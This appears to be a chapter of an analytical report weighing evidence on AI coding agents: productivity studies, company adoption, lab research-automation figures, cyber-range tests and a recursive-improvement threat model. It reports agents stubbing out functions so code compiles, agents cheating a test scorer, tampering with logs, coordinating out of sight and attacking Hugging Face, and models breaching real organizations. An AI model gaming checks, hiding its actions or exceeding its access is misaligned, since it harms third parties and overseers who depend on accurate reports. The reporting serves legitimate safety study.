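METR's first trial also shows why figures on use and output are poor substitutes for an experiment. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, but their tasks took longer. A company that counted lines would have recorded a large gain in productivity. Many developers also kept using Cursor, and some said that working with AI took less effort. People can have good reason to use a tool that makes work easier even if it doesn't make them faster, so growing use doesn't show that they are getting more done.

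Surveys have the same weakness. In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Their average estimate was that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was under way, and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been. METR asked about value rather than speed, so the answers don't contradict the trial's results, but they can't replace them.

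A trial supplies the missing comparison by measuring how long the same kind of task takes the same people without AI. But METR's trials stop when a single change is finished, and in a company, other people still have to review the change and release it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that this review became a bottleneck after firms adopted coding agents, so faster coding did not fully translate into more software.

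## Adoption of coding agents by companies

By 2026, many companies were using coding agents for much of their everyday programming, whereas experiments cover a few tasks at a time. This looks like strong evidence against the skeptics, since a company has little reason to keep paying for a tool that can't do the work. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the users had a real choice and what the companies got for their money.

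### The share of code that AI writes

Two companies that develop language models have reported how much of their own code AI writes:

| Company | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | more than 25% of new code |
| Google | Fall 2025 | 50% of new code |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% of new code |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | low single digits |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | more than 80% of merged code |

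Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave the first figure on an earnings call, according to Fortune (2024). The later ones appear in The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, which notes that human developers review the code. Anthropic's figures come from its own *When AI builds itself*. Both companies produced their own figures, and both sell models that write code. Google's first figure probably covers a different kind of help from the later ones, because the common tools of 2024 mostly completed what a programmer was already typing.

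None of these percentages measures how much of an engineer's work AI does. Suppose a change takes an engineer ten hours, three spent writing code and seven spent deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If AI writes three quarters of the code instantly, the engineer saves 2.25 hours, or about 23% of the total.

AI's share of the code can also rise because the total amount of code grows. An engineer who still writes 100 lines a day by hand and has an agent add 400 lines of small tools can report that AI writes 80% of the code, although the agent has replaced none of the engineer's earlier work. Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. Anthropic reports that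 its staff use Claude to build tools and do cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done, and concedes that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Evidence from outside the AI companies comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), which trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions in over 30 million changes on GitHub. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States. The description of the study's dataset, *Data from* (2026), estimates that this raised programmers' output of code contributions by only 3.6%. The first version of the study dates from June 2025, so it provides little evidence about the agents of 2026.

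### What companies report

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people from May and June. At organizations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organization was scaling some kind of agent in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. For coding agents alone, the share was 31% at the large organizations and about 20% overall.

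Only 37% of all respondents credited AI with any contribution to their organization's earnings, about the same as the year before. Use of AI therefore seems to be growing faster than profit from it. But the question covered all kinds of AI, and programming is a small part of many companies' costs, so coding agents could do a lot of useful work without visibly changing earnings. Respondents also had to judge AI's effect, which is hard when so much else affects profit.

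The survey also found that 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. This answer is more informative about what the agents can do because these organizations had an alternative, though the survey doesn't show how well the homemade versions worked.

### A company that set out to double its output

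In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

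The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of this rise may have had other causes. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their preferred model is, in simplified form,

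log(pull requests) = *d* + *m* + 0.11 · AI + 0.025 · log(1 + *L*)

Here *d* is the developer's usual level and *m* is whatever affected everyone in that month. AI is 1 if the developer was using it and 0 otherwise, and *L* is the number of lines AI had written for the developer up to the month before. At the usage levels of April 2026, the last two terms add to 0.38, and e<sup>0.38</sup> is 1.46, a rise of 46%. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

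Even 46% may be too high, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain was not statistically significant. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. By the end of the study period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, so here too the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of the gain in output.

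The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a public target. Features and bug fixes also increased faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The growth was mostly in newer code, with adoption raising output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This agrees with METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed experts down on large, mature projects.

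The evidence on quality is harder to interpret. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed about the same. These numbers are less reassuring because reviewers became less strict. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reversals are better evidence than merges because they happen after the code is in use, but they don't reflect bugs that nobody has noticed or code that will be hard to maintain.

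### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how much of the extra code written with AI coding tools ends up in finished software. The researchers used Microsoft data to identify when each developer first used a tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI in 2026 may use it privately.

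Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to about 140%, and agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180%. The gain was much smaller for results closer to a finished product:

| Output | Level with all three kinds of tool (1 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
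| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this by the human work that has to follow the coding, such as review and preparing a release. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A version with a single stage and equal weights shows what this means:

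*Y* = (½ · *C*<sup>−3</sup> + ½ · *H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

In a simplified model of software production, finished output (*Y*) depends on the amount of code (*C*) and human effort (*H*), all of which start at 1. If *C* rises to 2.8 while *H* stays the same, *Y* rises only to 1.24, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it only to 1.26. The full model has several stages and estimated weights. Human effort would limit output less if AI wrote code that needed less review or took over more of the later steps, so the estimate describes how people made software in these years, not a permanent limit.

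Usage data showed even less sign of a boom. More new apps appeared in the Apple and Google app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may account for much of the agents' work.

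All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as compressing only the middle of a programmer's job, but it doesn't support the older claim that language models can't do that middle part.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. None of the pull requests from early 2024 had detectable traces of AI, but 17% did by the end of the study. The true share is higher, because programmers often use AI without leaving a trace.

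Several earlier studies, as summarized by He and colleagues, found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's but that maintainers accept a smaller share of them. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026), which they also cite, found that programmers later rewrite or delete more of the code that agents contribute. At the company with the doubling target, however, AI-labeled changes merged as often as others of similar size by the same author. Developers there were submitting work to their own colleagues rather than to strangers on a public project.

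Acceptance of a pull request is a weak measure of its quality. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by a person together with AI closed without any explicit review. Of these pull requests, 67.5% came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and they went through faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members. Among purely human changes, those by non-owners went through more slowly and with more scrutiny than those by core members.

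In the AI organizations' repositories, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users probably account for it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate was already lower than other people's in early 2024, at about 50%, so agents can't account for the whole difference.

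### Rewriting Bun in Rust

The port of Bun from Zig to Rust is only one case, but its author has documented it unusually well. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and its 535,496 lines of Zig had recurring crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause these problems. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes how copies of Claude translated the program under his supervision in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he had early access to Claude Fable 5.

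He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down for the other copies. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two reviewed it for errors, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code without the translator's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by the failing tests.

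Sumner had to step in several times. The agents disrupted one another's work with version-control commands until he banned most of those commands. When he wanted the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing. He usually corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the code.

The result was easy to check because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and Bun's tests were in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they worked on either version. The suite makes over a million checks. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on all six platforms, without skipping or deleting any.

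The tests still missed 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the port and failed after it. One came from an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. In Zig, the line also performed a necessary step. The compiler leaves the similar-looking Rust line out of the version that users get, so the step no longer ran there.

Sumner puts the cost of porting Bun to Rust at about $165,000 at list prices and estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. These estimates come from an employee of Anthropic, which sells Claude, but the port itself is widely used. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

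This is good evidence that agents can complete a very large job, at least when an expert watches and corrects the process. It is much weaker evidence that they can design software, because a translation leaves few decisions about what the program should do. A new product also has no old version to compare it with and no finished set of tests.

### Pressure to use AI

Some programmers use agents because their employers require it. He et al. note that Shopify made effective use of AI a "fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Use can rise in such companies whether or not the agents help. Managers can also expect too much of AI. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the share of respondents who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported in 2026 that it had.

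However, pressure from management doesn't explain the results at the company with the doubling target. Output rose only about 10% across the board after the announcement. Most of the gain came as individual developers adopted AI and used it more, though colleagues who never adopted it faced the same target.

Spending is better evidence of a tool's value than the number of users, provided that buyers can judge what they get. At one company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, or about $19 per pull request at the end. The developers paid nothing, so their heavy use doesn't prove that each request was worth its price. But the company had its own records and could have stopped paying. In McKinsey's survey, about a fifth of respondents said that operating costs limited their use of AI, yet most expected their organization to invest more.

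The adoption record is stronger evidence that agents can do much of the work of programming than that companies have profited from using them. Hype can explain why a company buys agents for a year, and it fits the flat earnings and the unused apps, but it can't explain how the agents' code passes a million checks or runs on users' computers.

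## Records of research work inside AI laboratories

AI companies also use coding agents to develop new AI models, and in the fall of 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published figures on how well this works. The figures cover tasks that researchers needed done, so leaked test problems can't inflate them. But each company measured its own models by its own method, and outsiders can check little of what they reported.

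### OpenAI's task records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

According to an earlier OpenAI report from September with the same main title, the company judged success at the time by having an AI agent classify the outcome of each task. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

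This method may make the agents look better than they are. Checking that a program ran is easier than checking that an analysis was sound, so the excluded tasks may be ones that agents do badly. An AI judge can also miss faults. The Center for AI Safety's automated grader accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did.

The September report also claimed that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Even in October, the success rate on these tasks was 35%, so the claim can be true only of some multi-day tasks, or of agents that people steer.

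Success varied greatly by type of work. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
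| Writing code for the software that runs finished models | 25% |

In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. We would expect a different order if agents were good only at code. However, status updates may be easier to produce than infrastructure, and a judge may accept a plausible summary more readily than a program that crashes.

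### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026). For example, if a fifth of delegated tasks are monitoring and the rest are code for running models, agents complete about 36% of them at the success rates in the table. If researchers then learn what agents are good at and make monitoring half of what they delegate, the completion rate rises to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

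Changes in the tasks researchers delegate may have raised the agents' success rate. Monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew noticeably between January and August, and agents do best at both. But researchers who trust an agent more may also give it the hard three-hour tasks they used to keep for themselves, which would lower its success rate. The September report found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer work. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. OpenAI could separate changes in the models from changes in the tasks by giving old and new models the same sample of past requests.

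Researchers use agents much more than before. At list prices, the median researcher's use rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Researchers don't pay for this use themselves, but OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Researchers also seem to need less technical help from colleagues. Several teams that held office hours for technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements.

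The main ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. Infobae reports that some of them described working out ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, and that one said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for either model.

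### Anthropic's automation index

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the estimate depends on how accurately Claude judges its own role.

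This percentage, like the share of code written by AI, can rise even if Claude replaces none of the researchers' earlier work. For example, Claude might run many small experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much agents increase a researcher's total output, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before. In all of his models, coding agents had at least doubled each researcher's effective output. The models assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers gives a reason to doubt that assumption, since 17 times as many lines of code led to only 1.3 times as many releases.

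### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues from these company records that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. At 80% success, he puts the time horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's tasks and nine minutes for Google's. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Google's data, released with Gemini 4 Argon, cover only one period, so they cannot show a trend.

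Those estimates are based on newer models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They use the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points, as it did among the models METR had tested. This extrapolation isn't the main source of the gap, because Naam's version of METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, an older model, an 80% horizon of four hours, which is already 15 times OpenAI's figure.

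The choice of an 80% standard matters more, especially for growth. One can see this by fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates for the two task lengths. If the typical task in each group lies at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the results are:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
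| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same records therefore imply fast growth by one standard and slow by the other. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the fitted curve gives only a small gain on short ones because the agents' success rate now falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict, which fits the lower row.

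That row is sensitive to small changes in the data, though, because both groups of tasks are far longer than 16 minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is also partly luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's data upward. Employers who want dependable help have good reason to care about the 80% figure, but the 50% figure is more reliable for estimating a trend.

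Naam made his adjustment because some requests are ambiguous or impossible, and because an agent's tools sometimes fail. Such requests matter a lot when the required success rate is high. If a tenth of all tasks are impossible, an agent has to solve 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if a fifth are impossible, it has to solve every one. Removing a tenth of the tasks from the October figures as impossible raises the 80% horizon in the calculation above from 16 minutes to 26. This correction is sizable but far too small to close a 33-fold gap, and Naam says his conclusions change little under different assumptions.

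Differences in whose time is measured could explain much more. METR's times come from skilled people new to a project, and in its earlier comparison outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's systems, a 16-minute task there could count as one to five hours in METR's suite. Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, and replies that his gaps are larger. They are, but a tenfold difference would reduce the OpenAI gap to about threefold. This explanation fails if OpenAI instead estimated the time for a generally skilled outsider.

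METR has replied that the figures for its own more expensive tasks are closer to OpenAI's. If so, part of the gap comes from the benchmark's choice of tasks and might shrink as METR adds more of the expensive ones. Until someone times the same people on both kinds of task, the records are strong evidence that a benchmark horizon overstates what agents can do unattended in a company, but not that the true horizon is 33 times shorter.

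### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Success on single tasks doesn't show whether AI research as a whole is moving faster. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length, METR had access to scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff.

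METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR based this partly on a 1.9-fold speedup on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was less precise in its overall estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

According to Infobae, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, though METR stressed that this figure is very uncertain. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI would have been about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

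The timing is one piece of evidence, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. The staff's own estimates are weaker evidence. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

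METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full, he said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. Because of the redactions, the public must rely on METR's judgment, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team partly disagreed about the findings.

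METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

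The August report mattered because Anthropic had promised extra security and monitoring before AI doubled the pace of the company's research. The report put the speedup at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez writes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, and that Anthropic acknowledged in its later filing for a stock market listing that it had crossed the twofold threshold.

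### Other explanations for the acceleration

A single large investment can raise benchmark scores. In May, before the investigation, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Mythos was ahead of the trend because Anthropic had made an unusually big jump in training compute, which it could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it might be about five times larger. Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agents' failures, later raised the same objection to METR's result. Rodriguez reports that Ord estimates progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after adjusting for that jump.

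Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main evidence that Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but readers can't assess the unpublished evidence. The public evidence supports 1.4 about as well as 1.9.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, since its speedup looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. METR acknowledges this possibility and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

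OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. On its internal version of the same kind of index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measured 14 points a year for the whole field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, and it notes that its models score higher on its own version. If agents had doubled the pace of research everywhere, the difference would probably be larger. But until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, so most of this period came before the agents were heavily used.

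According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much is due to AI. It doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute and accepted that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Spending and AI may also overlap as explanations. If Anthropic spends more on running research agents, any resulting acceleration is due to both. Separating their effects would require knowing what the same money would have achieved without agents, and no company has published such a comparison.

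Anthropic's index may exaggerate progress on work that is hard to score, but it can also miss progress. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that an internal model was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, about a month's progress, but showed a big jump on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers.

### Outside tests of open-ended research

Peter Kirgis, Andrew Schwartz, Stephan Rabanser and others tested agents on questions that had no known answer when the agents were trained. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, their July 2026 account, calls this method a shadow evaluation. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to write their own papers, which those researchers reviewed.

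The agents did all the engineering, but the authors clearly rejected both papers. The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious goals, and they never changed course after that. They used AI tools to review their drafts and got many of the criticisms that the experts later made, but responded mostly by adding caveats. Both finished with over half their budget for model use unspent, though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

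These failures fit OpenAI's records, in which people still supply most of the ideas. They are also more specific than the old claim that language models can't plan. The agents made and carried out plans, but they were bad at judging which plan was worth more work.

Two papers are a very small sample, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as badly on one of them. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would help with any bias against AI but hardly with the preference for their own approach, because the original authors would recognize a different answer to their own question. No one has run the same test on the much stronger models from that fall.

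Agents have done better on research software, where the scientific question is already settled. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight projects from a report by OpenAI and academic partners. In one, agents rebuilt STAR, a program that finds where pieces of genetic material belong in a genome. The new version gave the same results as the old one on more than 99.8% of 10,000 test sequences. Another project combined 15 quality checks in one program and cut the running time on a large data set from over 15 hours to 15 minutes. The agents could not reliably judge whether their results were scientifically correct, so the researchers spent more of their time checking and less of it writing code.

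## Whether autonomy in software and research is enough for danger

Even if the skeptics are right that agents are strong only in software and in research whose results a computer can check, such agents might still be dangerous. They might do serious harm through software alone, or speed up AI research until it produces the general abilities they lack. These two arguments rely on different evidence, so a skeptic can accept one and reject the other.

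### Harm through software alone

The direct argument has four premises:

1. Hospitals, banks, power companies and governments depend on software, so people who break into it can cause serious harm.
2. Agents can carry out such break-ins with little human help.
3. Somebody will use agents for this, or the agents will do it unasked.
4. Defenders will not stop enough of the attacks.

Few people dispute the first premise, since criminals were shutting down hospital computers for ransom long before language models could program. The argument doesn't require a general agent, so someone can accept it and still believe that current methods will never lead to general intelligence. But they can't then treat the lack of generality as a guarantee of safety.

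### Simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studies the second premise with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

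ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance could explain the increase from three successes to six, since each version made only ten attempts. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

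The ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders and don't penalize an agent for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI also told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them.

Alarms could make such attacks much less likely to succeed. If each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that ended the attack, the chance of finishing unnoticed would be 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%, and a success rate of 30% would fall to about 6%. An attacker who tried 50 such networks would still take over at least one about 95% of the time, if the attempts were independent. The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defenses, which should give a better estimate than the illustrative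 5% used here.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. The 2025 version of that framework reserves this level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The rating is OpenAI's judgment of its own model and partly a precaution, so it is weaker evidence than a published success rate against defended networks would be. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities, which makes misuse harder as long as nobody else has a comparable model without such limits.

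### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

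The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scorer worked. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

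This incident is strong evidence that agents can act on their own for days. Unlike the agents of 2023, these divided up work, shared results and reached a real company's systems, although nobody had told them to attack it. The incident also suggests that an agent can be dangerous without wanting power or having some other grand aim, since the attack apparently grew out of an effort to score well.

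The incident is weaker evidence about what agents would do in ordinary use. OpenAI had given these agents hacking problems in an environment that failed to keep them away from outside systems. Developers also commonly switch off safeguards for such tests, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack. The known damage was limited. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish which safeguards were active and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behavior, which would help show how likely it is to recur outside a test.

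Anthropic had similar failures. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into real organizations during misconfigured tests. An agent in a badly isolated test may not be able to tell a real target from a simulated one, so such a breach doesn't prove that the agent would knowingly attack a stranger, but it still compromises the stranger's system.

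The incidents also test how well people can supervise agents. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

### Control and defense

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between an AI system's capability and its power, which depends on what people let it affect. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can control a system more intelligent than they are by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. The misconfigured tests partly fit this view, since better isolation might have prevented the breaches. But OpenAI and Anthropic failed to prevent them despite having more expertise in controlling agents than nearly all of their customers.

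Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to be slow to give AI control over important work, because mistakes there have serious consequences. Slow adoption protects a hospital from its own agents, but a criminal can still use an agent to attack a hospital that has never bought any AI. Slow adoption is therefore a weak reply to the direct argument.

Their better reply is that defenders can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. AISI agrees that the capabilities are useful for both attack and defense, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, an alliance with rival developers and other companies for cybersecurity testing. How much this helps defenders depends on how fast they can act. An agent may find a flaw in minutes, but people still have to check the fix and install it everywhere. Chen and Stratton found that human review was already a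 bottleneck for companies with coding agents. A large software company can probably handle checking and installing fixes much better than a small hospital with no security staff.

The direct argument therefore supports fear of serious harm, especially to poorly defended organizations, more than fear of catastrophe. Many victims can restore their data from backups or run equipment by hand. To kill large numbers of people, an attack would have to make physical systems fail in ways their operators couldn't stop. Neither the ranges nor the incidents show an agent doing that in the real world.

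### Agents that improve AI

The indirect argument is older than language models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". The present version starts from weaker machines:

1. Agents speed up the research that produces better agents.
2. Each improvement makes possible another that is at least as large, so progress can continue without more people or chips.
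3. The research produces the abilities that agents lack, such as good judgment, and not just higher scores on tasks a computer can check.
4. Those abilities arrive before people know how to control them.

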